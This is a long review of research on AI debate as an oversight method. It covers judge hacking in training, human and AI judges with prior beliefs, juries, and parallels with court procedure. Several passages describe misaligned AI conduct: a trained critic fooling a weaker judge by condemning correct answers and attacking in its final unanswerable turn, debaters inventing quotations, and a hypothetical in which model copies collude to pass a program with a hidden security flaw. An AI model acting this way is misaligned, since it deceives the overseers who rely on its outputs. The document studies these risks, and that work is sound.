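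The solver's first answers improved, but not because the arguments were better. Before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in bold capitals, and the solver's rebuttals used capitals and accusations too. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides. Even when the critic was instructed to mislead the weakened judge and kept inventing errors throughout training, the solver's accuracy rose about as much as usual.

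### When the critic learned to beat the judge

Another team trained debaters on competition mathematics at about the same time, with a less encouraging result. Its debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and its weaker judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver still became more accurate, and it improved more than a solver trained without a critic.

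A solver can improve even under a judge who accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, because the judge still rewards right answers more often. But relying on this gap for training is precarious, since a slightly more persuasive critic could eliminate it.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems, and they suspect this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to reason more briefly. That could explain why accuracy rose, but not why the critic was so successful at fooling the judge.

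Speaking last doesn't explain it either, because the critic also spoke last in the main experiment at Google DeepMind, where the judge still performed well. The length limit is a more likely explanation. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as a critic limited to 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate the debate when they removed the limit.

The judge's ability to check what it reads probably matters as well. The critic's bluffs succeeded more often once the researchers stopped Flash Lite from working through the solutions step by step. In the Qwen experiment, the critic took longer to exploit a stronger judge. This fits the view of Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only if the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. Changes made within individual experiments support both explanations, but no one has yet varied length and judge together,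 so their relative importance is unknown.

### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this question in 2026 without training anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker Qwen model scored the resulting debates. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew $n$ solutions at random from the 50 and used the one that did best with the judge. The solution ranked $k$th from the bottom would win this selection with probability

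$$\left(\frac{k}{50}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{50}\right)^n.$$

The top solution's chance rises from 2% with $n=1$ to 18% with $n=10$ and 33% with $n=20$. Raising $n$ therefore imitates more training against the judge, and the researchers could do the same separately for the critic.

When the judge read only the solutions, stronger selection sometimes lowered accuracy, for instance on programming problems. Adding a critic reduced or removed this effect. Selecting the critic's most successful objections made no significant difference, so an ordinary critic following instructions did about as well as an optimised one. A rebuttal helped on programs and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

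In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked the same as or worse than using no critic. The two results may be compatible. Selecting from 50 solutions can find one that the judge happens to rate highly on a single problem, but only training can develop a trick and apply it to thousands of problems. A fixed critic might be adequate until the solver learns what the critic misses. Arcadia's main analysis also covered only 28 problems, and its debaters had no private reasoning, so critics sometimes listed several false objections before reaching a real one. The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss a small benefit from a better critic.

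### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training, which suggests that the gap in ability determines how soon hacking begins. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the judge's own quality matters more. He trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems without a critic, using 12 combinations of model and judge.

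The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of new problems before training. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Ranks right above wrong | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Solver's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 76% | 43% → 99% | 2% |
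| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 74% | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 76% | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 83% | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 84% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 84% | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 89% | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Judges that were better at the start ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 over all 12 combinations. Size alone was a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were fooled to very different degrees. A developer choosing a judge would do better to test candidates on problems with known answers than to compare their sizes.

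To study how quickly models fooled their judges, Wang compared combinations of model and judge chosen in advance. A 0.5-billion-parameter model fooled its 3-billion judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion model fooled its 7-billion judge. If the size gap determined the speed, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long, because it was about six times the size of its model and the 7-billion judge only about five times. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas overseers worry about judges that are smaller. The one smaller judge could solve the problems about as well as the model in training.

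Even the best judge in the table made elementary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the 1.5-billion model added these up to 31. The judge accepted the answer. Averaged over repeated runs, no combination of model and judge raised accuracy by more than four points, although single runs gained up to 8.5. Rewarding the 1.5-billion model for verified answers raised its accuracy by an average of 5.4 points. (The smaller model gained little from verified answers either, so the judges weren't the only obstacle there.)

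Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason with small judges that don't, on tasks without an answer key, and had a much larger model grade the results. Models trained by either kind of judge eventually earned very high rewards, but the larger model's grades fell to a very low level when the judges didn't reason. With reasoning judges, the grades peaked higher and still fell as training went on, though by less.

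## Human judges who start with a belief, alone and in juries

A judge usually has some opinion before anyone starts to argue. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the failed debates about science-fiction stories, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition, even though the judges had never seen the text. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. An overseer would want a debate to correct her false opinions without changing her true ones.

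### Opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 debates and a consultant arguing for an assigned verdict in 448 consultancies. It could cite scientific sources, and judges could question it over three rounds. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

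| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The two groups were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so their general views can't have decided many of their verdicts. Someone who believes that masks work may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The experiment therefore tested people with strong views, but those views were not necessarily wrong about the claims they judged.

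Debate's lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptical ones, but that difference may be due to chance. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, and the difference was not statistically significant in a model that accounted for these repeats (p = 0.13).

The overall figure for consultancy combines large changes in opposite directions. By calculation from the published breakdown, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. The consultant moved people about equally far either way, much as the persuasive models did in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

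Consultancy also made people surer of their mistakes. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancies and 10 in debates. Rahman and colleagues also report Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debates and 0.335 for consultancies, and a judge who always said 50% would get 0.25. These scores are only rough, because some judges rated their confidence in their own verdict below 40%, which makes little sense as a probability when there are only two possible verdicts.

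### Ten scientific topics

In October 2026, the team that had studied AI debaters' own opinions ran a larger experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each of the 507 human participants judged one session, and the experiment tied their general beliefs more closely to the questions.

The ten topics were scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. On supersonic aircraft, for example, participants first chose whether people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound or nobody has managed it reliably. They then chose between two more specific statements, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. About half the participants chose the false general statement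 for their topic.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. Its opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. That reply would appeal to a judge who already believed no such aircraft existed.

| What the person read | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
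|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, followed by a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

In the second row, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. If people changed their minds at random, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, or 2.8% after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The improvement is probably real, but the judges' final accuracy was not far above chance. They got 53 answers right out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

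The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks in the table. A significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another don't establish a difference between the groups. If the two methods were equally good, a nine-point gap in final accuracy would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, based on the published counts. The debate group also had more room to improve, because its members with a false general belief started out right only 20% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those in the consultancy group.

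To allow for the unequal starts, the next table tracks people whose first answer was right separately from those whose first answer was wrong. It uses the published figures from both experiments.

| | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Scientific topics, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

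Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either experiment, but it created far fewer new ones. On the scientific topics, the difference between 11% with debate and 44% with consultancy is hard to attribute to chance, even with only about 40 people in each group. Debate probably created fewer mistakes because someone defends the right answer, whereas a judge who starts with that answer and faces a dishonest consultant hears no argument for it.

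Debate also had the advantage that readers could see twice as much argument, because the consultant had the same 100 words per turn as each debater. But these readers couldn't ask questions, as people in the consultancies could.

The answer key may also contain errors. The researchers wrote the statements from sources they considered reliable, but no subject expert checked them. For example, the key marks as true the statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends largely on what counts as an organ.

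#### Does the correction carry over?

In another test, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, they were asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debates, so the researchers conclude that the benefit of debate appears to carry over to related questions.

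The data are too thin to show whether any transfer occurred. People answered different questions before and after, so the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The researchers instead compared 58.4% with the 50% expected from guessing, and got p = 1.0 after correcting for other tests. Without the correction, p would be about 0.14, which is still weak evidence but stronger than 1.0 suggests. The estimated difference from the ordinary debates was 0.8 points, but its 95% interval runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is consistent with full transfer or none.

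### Why AI judges gained less

The researchers gave the same debates to eight AI models, all weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
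| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), and its accuracy also fell in consultancies, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the contrast with people. The facts were likely in the models' training data, so an honest debater had little to tell them, while a dishonest one could still mislead them. The participants knew much less, so they had more to learn. This would also explain why AI judges gained so much from debates about stories they couldn't see. A model whose accuracy falls after a debate therefore isn't necessarily a worse judge than a person. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time after a debate, and people were right 58% of the time.

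For the small models, much of the fall came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%.

The researchers also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to them in ability, and the small models too far below. But people presumably had the largest disadvantage in these debates, and they still improved, so the suggestion explains these results only if people also differ from small models in some other way.

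The researchers instructed the model judges to hold a false belief, to imitate people who have one. Debate often strengthened that belief. After debate, these judges' accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, although it rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told each model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The figures may therefore measure how a model weighs two conflicting instructions rather than how a person gives up a belief.

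In the COVID-19 experiment, role-play had the opposite effect and made GPT-4o a more accurate judge. It was right after 69.8% of debates as an ordinary judge, and after 78.5% when it took on the human judges' demographic details and opinions and the debaters knew these details and opinions too. Nobody has explained the improvement.

### Votes and discussions

The October 2026 experiment also looked at juries. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it with a few other people for three to ten minutes, in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Others exchanged arguments with two AI models that defended opposite answers. To study voting, the researchers sorted 216 people who had already judged alone into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted.

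| Type of jury | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first two rows give the share of juries that were right, and the last two give the share of individuals who were right. Only the gains from debate in the first two rows were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each).

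In a weighted vote, each judge's vote counts in proportion to her confidence. Suppose three officials vote on whether the 160 pups in the rat study are independent. Two say yes, with confidence of 40 and 35. The third, who has bred animals, correctly says no, with confidence of 90. The weighted vote is 90 to 75 for no, which overrides the mistaken two-to-one majority.

The rule works only if people who are right tend to be more confident. This was broadly true after debates. Among people who had read a debate, either alone or before a discussion, those with confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. After consultancies, average confidence was 73, although accuracy had not improved. If an advocate had raised the first two officials' confidence to 73, they would have won by 146 to 90.

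Confidence weighting did best in the experiment, but only slightly, with 47 of the 72 juries right compared with 45 for the next best method. The significant results compare the same juries before and after a debate, so they mostly show again that debate helped, and they don't show that a jury beats a single judge.

Simple arithmetic suggests that a jury of three can't add much. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

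$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=64.8\%.$$

If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35.2%, because voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, right or wrong. Juries in which most members started with a false general belief were right 19% of the time before the debate and still less than half the time after it (42%, or 44% with weighted votes).

Discussion left accuracy where the debate had put it. It did raise confidence, from 66 to 71 on average in the groups of people.

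#### When the right side is outnumbered

AI panels behaved worse in discussion. The researchers built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave two a true belief and the third a false one, or the reverse. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

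Minority judges changed their answer more often when they were right. In the panels of three without forced agreement, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. The researchers take this as a sign that wrong positions may be more persuasive when neither side has an advantage, which would count against the 2018 assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Judges in these data clearly tended to join the majority, but the evidence that wrong positions are more persuasive is weak, because the difference between correct and mistaken minorities in panels of three could easily be chance.

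The pattern reversed when the panels mixed five models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave in to the majority 11% of the time, and mistaken minorities 28% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58% to 64% but lowered that of uniform panels of seven from 51% to 48%.

Variety may not be why the mixed panels did better. They included models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had dropped an assigned false belief in debate more readily than Claude Sonnet 4. Replacing some copies of a less flexible judge with more flexible ones could help even if the replacements were identical. The researchers also changed the personas at the same time as the models, and they did not test voting with mixed panels.

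### Errors that a whole jury shares

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) show in a theoretical paper that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and they argue that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

The danger is greatest in protocols where debaters repeatedly split a question and choose which part to pursue. If a judge errs at random, running the debate several times will usually expose a lie. But a judge may be right about 99% of questions and always wrong about the other 1%, such as whether littermates count separately. A dishonest debater who knows which questions she gets wrong can steer every debate towards one of them, and repeating the debate will give the same wrong verdict.

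*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) tries to deal with such errors by changing the rules. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may replace the human answers to up to that fraction of questions with whatever he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such replacement. Her argument would usually fail if it depended on one human answer, but it might succeed if it had many separate supports.

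The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they usually meet and about most of the strange ones that trained debaters bring them. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ on questions where nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes check against slower and more expensive human judgement. Otherwise they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. He admitted that with this method developers would be choosing $\varepsilon$ to keep the system competitive instead of to keep it safe.

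A diverse jury is meant to leave the dishonest debater fewer errors to exploit. Suppose each of three jurors has a blind spot, a fixed 1% of questions that the juror always gets wrong. If the blind spots are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on only about 3 questions in 10,000. If all three jurors have the same blind spot, the majority will be wrong on the full 1%, and voting helps as little as it did in the AI panels that Laddha and colleagues tested.

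The jury results fit the pessimistic half of this argument well. When most of the Claude Sonnet 4 judges on a panel had been assigned a false belief, the majority vote of three judges was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. With seven judges, accuracy rose from 17% to 21%. The support for diverse juries comes mainly from the mixed panels of seven, which have complications of their own.

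Neither result tests the case the theory is about, because the debaters argued fixed statements, did not know what the jurors believed, and had not been trained against them. A debater trained before a jury would be rewarded for finding errors its members share. To make that harder, an overseer has to choose jurors who make different mistakes on the questions that will come up. People who differ in age, politics or profession may still all make the same mistake, such as counting 160 rat pups as 160 independent pieces of evidence.

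## Courts as a model for AI debate, and where the comparison fails

AI debate resembles a jury trial, in which people who know little about a case decide between two advocates who know a great deal. Lawyers have disagreed for well over a century about whether this is a good way to find the truth. Their evidence about trials applies to AI debate only where the two are alike.

### Two ways to run a trial

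In adversarial procedure, common in English-speaking countries, each side gathers evidence for its own case, and a judge or jury decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry and decides what evidence to look for. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a study of how online platforms handle complaints, points out that every real legal system mixes the two.

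Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes how differently inquisitorial and adversarial courts treat a witness. Suppose a driver is on trial for killing a pedestrian, and a shopkeeper saw the accident. An inquisitorial judge, who has already read a file summarising what the shopkeeper knows, asks him to tell the story in his own words and then questions him. The lawyers may add a few questions at the end. In an adversarial court, the prosecutor calls the shopkeeper, having probably gone over his testimony with him beforehand, and asks narrow questions that bring out the car's speed. The defence lawyer then cross-examines him to try to show that he couldn't have judged the speed from inside his shop.

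Both procedures have weaknesses. A judge who has read the file forms a theory early and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. Jurors can keep an open mind for longer, but they hear only what at least one side wants them to hear. If the shopkeeper noticed something that would embarrass both sides, neither lawyer will ask about it. Jurors usually can't ask questions themselves, even if they wonder about something as simple as whether the street lights were on.

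| Task | Adversarial court | Inquisitorial court | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evidence | Each side's lawyers | The judge or a state agency | The debaters |
| Questioning | Mostly the lawyers | Mostly the judge | The debaters and sometimes the judge |
| Enforcing the rules | The judge | The judge | Software and the researchers |
| Deciding the facts | A jury or judge | The judge | A person or a weaker AI model |

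An AI counterpart to the inquisitorial judge is harder to find. In a consultancy, the judge asks the questions, but the consultant controls the evidence. A critic that is allowed to agree with an answer comes closer, since it can examine the answer without taking a side, but it reports to a judge instead of deciding the case.

### What economists expect from opposing advocates

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asks whether an arbitrator should investigate a dispute himself or let the two parties make their cases. In Shin's model, hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator would be as well informed as they are on average, because he can decide which party has to prove its case.

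In a simplified example, a contractor and a client disagree about whether some work was finished on time, and both versions are equally likely. If the work was on time, the contractor has a 90% chance of having a record that proves it. If the work was late, the client has only a 10% chance of having proof. Either party can hide a record but cannot forge one. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds the decisive record half the time and otherwise guesses, so he is right 75% of the time.

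Now suppose the arbitrator lets the parties present their cases and rules for the contractor only if it produces proof. A contractor that was late always loses, and one that was on time wins 90% of the time, so the arbitrator is right 95% of the time. Even a lack of proof is useful evidence, because a contractor that had finished on time would probably have been able to show it. If each party had only a 50% chance of having proof, however, this rule would be right 75% of the time, the same as if the arbitrator investigated alone.

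This advantage can remain even when the debaters are equally well informed, as two copies of one model are when they have read the same material, because one answer can still be easier to prove than the other. In the debate about the alien ship, the judge could have required the side that relied on bounty hunters to quote a line about them, and ruled against that side when it didn't.

People may not draw such conclusions from silence, though. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied mock disputes in which the decisive fact never came out, and the decision makers did not reason as Shin's model assumes. Those in the adversarial version were also more likely to split the disputed amount equally, which is a natural response to two conflicting stories but rarely the right answer.

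### Two extremes or an average

Opposing parties know more about their case than a court does, but a court is neutral. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare these advantages by treating each procedure as a way of estimating a number. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on each side's most favourable piece of evidence, their inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample, and neither method is always better.

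Suppose ten measurements are equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the true value. One side presents the highest and the other the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. For $n$ measurements, the variances of the two estimates are

$$\text{midpoint: }\frac{1}{2(n+1)(n+2)}=\frac{1}{264},\qquad \text{average: }\frac{1}{12n}=\frac{1}{120}.$$

The court that hears only two measurements, both chosen by interested parties, makes an estimate with less than half the variance of the estimate made by the court that averages all ten, because the measurements have sharp limits and the extremes show where those limits are.

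The result changes when a few values are much larger than the rest. Suppose the dispute is about the average delay a machine's breakdowns cause at a factory. The true average is one day, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. Among ten delays, the longest averages 2.93 days and the shortest 0.1, so the midpoint between them averages 1.51 days, about 50% too high. With 100 delays, the midpoint averages 2.60 days, so more evidence makes the estimate worse. A court that knew the delays were exponentially distributed could correct for this, but with ten delays its estimate would still have a variance of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the plain average.

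Kobayashi and Froeb use the difference between the two sides' best evidence rather than the midpoint, but the two can be equivalent. If the plaintiff's best evidence is worth 8 and the defendant's is worth 3, the difference is 5. If evidence for the defendant is counted as negative, the midpoint between 8 and −3 is 2.5, or half the difference. This example leaves out the cost of evidence, which their model includes.

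*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) concludes that when one interested party selects the evidence, the selection can help the person evaluating it, but can do harm when extreme values are common. This matters for debates about research, where one debater can choose the most alarming of hundreds of studies and the other can choose the most reassuring. A judge who hears only those two may know little about the typical result.

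### Competing interpretations

Advocates can also disagree about what known evidence means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, study a dispute over damages in which both sides have seen all the evidence and each proposes an interpretation and a figure. If the court always recognises the better-supported interpretation, either side can beat an exaggeration with a more plausible one. Both sides therefore end up proposing the best interpretation, and the court gets the right figure even though it couldn't have worked out that figure itself.

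A court that makes mistakes gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In the model, if $L_P$ and $L_D$ measure how well the evidence fits the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations, the plaintiff wins with probability

$$\frac{L_P^{\lambda}}{L_P^{\lambda}+L_D^{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is larger for a more discerning court. Suppose the evidence fits the defendant's interpretation four times as well. The defendant wins 94% of the time if $\lambda$ is 2, 80% if it is 1, and only 67% if it is 0.5. Before a poor court, a plaintiff can therefore demand much more without greatly reducing the chance of getting it. The resulting awards tend to favour whichever side has the more extreme and less likely interpretation, but this bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence grows.

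An AI debate between two fixed answers mostly avoids this problem, because the winner gets the same reward however extreme its answer is. The problem could return if debaters proposed their own figures, such as how much a drug reduces the weight of rat pups, and got more reward the further they moved the judge's estimate.

Economists also disagree about whether competition corrects a jury's bias. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes one model in which it does and another in which it can make the bias worse. The result depends partly on the kind of bias. If a juror starts out as if she had already heard three pieces of evidence for the plaintiff, the defendant can produce three more to offset them. If she discounts everything the defendant presents, each extra piece of evidence sways her less, and the defendant may decide it isn't worth producing.

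### What the mock trials tested

In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation counteracts bias. According to Damaska, they asked college students to decide whether a man attacked in a tavern had used lawful force in self-defence. The researchers wrote 50 short factual statements, half in the man's favour and half against him, and led some students to expect that he was guilty. In the adversarial version, one person read the damaging statements from a table marked "prosecution" and another read the favourable ones from a table marked "defense". In the other version, one person read all 50.

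Students who did not expect the man to be guilty reached similar verdicts whether or not one person read all the statements. Those who expected guilt were significantly more likely to find him guilty when one person read them all. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements.

Damaska objects that this experiment did not compare the two legal procedures. An inquisitorial judge questions witnesses and looks for evidence, but the students in both versions only listened to statements they were supposed to accept as true. The experiment was more like a test of closing arguments. The case also had no established right answer, so the students who resisted their bias may have been wrong.

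He proposed a better test, in which witnesses would watch a film of a staged crime and then be questioned by either a judge or opposing lawyers. Researchers could check the judges' findings against the film, and could plant a witness who lied. AI debate experiments that use questions with known answers meet his main requirement, since they measure accuracy as well as changes of opinion.

Block, Parker and colleagues gave the decision maker a more realistic role in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010, first appeared in 2000). In the adversarial version, a referee stayed passive while two parties controlled which facts came out. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation, and the parties were only witnesses. The party who deserved to lose, called Mr. Wrong, had information that would discredit him.

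The inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate verdicts when only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial version did better when his opponent, Mr. Right, had a clue about it. An opponent has good reason to expose such a fact, but he needs some idea of what to look for.

Two copies of one model that have read the same documents probably resemble the pair in which Mr. Right had a clue, because each can work out what it would hide in the other's place. This is an inference from an experiment on people, but it fits the results of Michael and colleagues, whose judges did better with two debaters who had both read the story than when they questioned a single consultant.

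The resemblance ends if one copy knows something the other can't access. Suppose the AI system that wrote the 200-page rat study first analysed the litter averages, found no effect of the drug, and left this analysis out. A second copy that reads only the finished report sees no sign of the missing analysis, even though it is just as capable. An overseer could help the second copy by showing it the full record of the work, including abandoned analyses.

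### Borrowing rules of evidence

One lawyer has suggested that AI debate should borrow from evidence law, which governs what a jury may hear. American federal courts generally admit relevant evidence, with many exceptions. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules limit the use of second-hand statements and the use of a person's character to show what they did. Many of these exceptions exist because jurors tend to misjudge certain kinds of evidence, which courts have had a long time to identify. Developers could train debaters not to use arguments that rely on such evidence, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

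In the dispute over the 160 rat pups, the defender might list 80 published papers that treat littermates as independent. The list is somewhat relevant but could easily mislead the official, so a mediator applying Rule 403 might remove it. To remove it, the mediator would have to know that this common practice is often a mistake. A court can leave such decisions to a judge who has more training than the jurors. But if the official had a trustworthy mediator who understood statistics, she could simply ask the mediator about the pups.

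Rules that need no expert judgement avoid this difficulty. For example, a program could enforce the word limit on critics in Google DeepMind's debate training without evaluating the mathematics.

Evidence law also has aims other than finding the truth. Legal privilege protects confidential conversations between lawyers and their clients, even if these would settle the case. The Law Association of New Zealand reports a critic's complaint that adversarial civil procedure allows parties to withhold important facts by claiming privilege. A developer has no such reason to protect a debater's secrets. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes nearly the opposite: each debater can inspect the other's internal workings and show the judge any evidence of bad intentions. Before borrowing a legal rule, developers would therefore need to ask whether it helps jurors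 reach the truth or protects something else.

#### Cross-examination

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Judge Marvin Frankel thought it was largely a weapon, "equally lethal for heroes and villains". Damaska sees some merit in both views. A hostile questioner may be better at exposing a faulty memory, but even a well-meaning one can make reliable testimony look doubtful. German law has permitted cross-examination since 1877, but German courts weren't using it when Damaska wrote.

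Fluet and Lanzi (2021) analyse cross-examination in a mathematical model and find that it makes decisions worse. Both parties become less likely to gather information, and true testimony too often looks false. Letting the witness's own side question them again afterwards gives the court more information but doesn't always improve decisions.

A critic can make a correct solution look wrong, much as a hostile cross-examination can make an honest witness look unreliable. The solver can respond with a rebuttal, but in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues this helped only when the judge was very weak. AI debate also allows a debater to question an earlier copy of its opponent, which is impossible in court because a witness can't testify again with no memory of what they have already said.

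### Opponents with the same mind

Opposing lawyers are different people, but AI debaters are often copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Using two different models would help only if they miss different flaws, and one might be the better advocate.

Copies could also collude. Lawyers for opposing clients usually gain little by helping each other, though Damaska notes that both sides sometimes want to keep the same fact out of court. AI debaters oppose each other only because of how they are rewarded. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that if the rewards are not zero-sum, debaters have an incentive to cooperate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

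Zero-sum rewards may not be enough if a model cares about something other than winning. Suppose it wants its overseers to approve a program with a hidden security flaw. One copy of the model could defend the program while another attacked its style and speed without mentioning the flaw. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, since each could expect the other to reach the same conclusion. The attacker would lose the debate and some reward, but the program would pass. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tests how debate works as models become more capable, acknowledges that its simple version of debate assumes both debaters will genuinely oppose each other.

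### Lies and penalties

A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a lawyer who fabricates evidence can lose the right to practise. Both can happen long after the trial. An AI debater that lies during training normally loses reward only if the judge notices the lie and rules against the debater.

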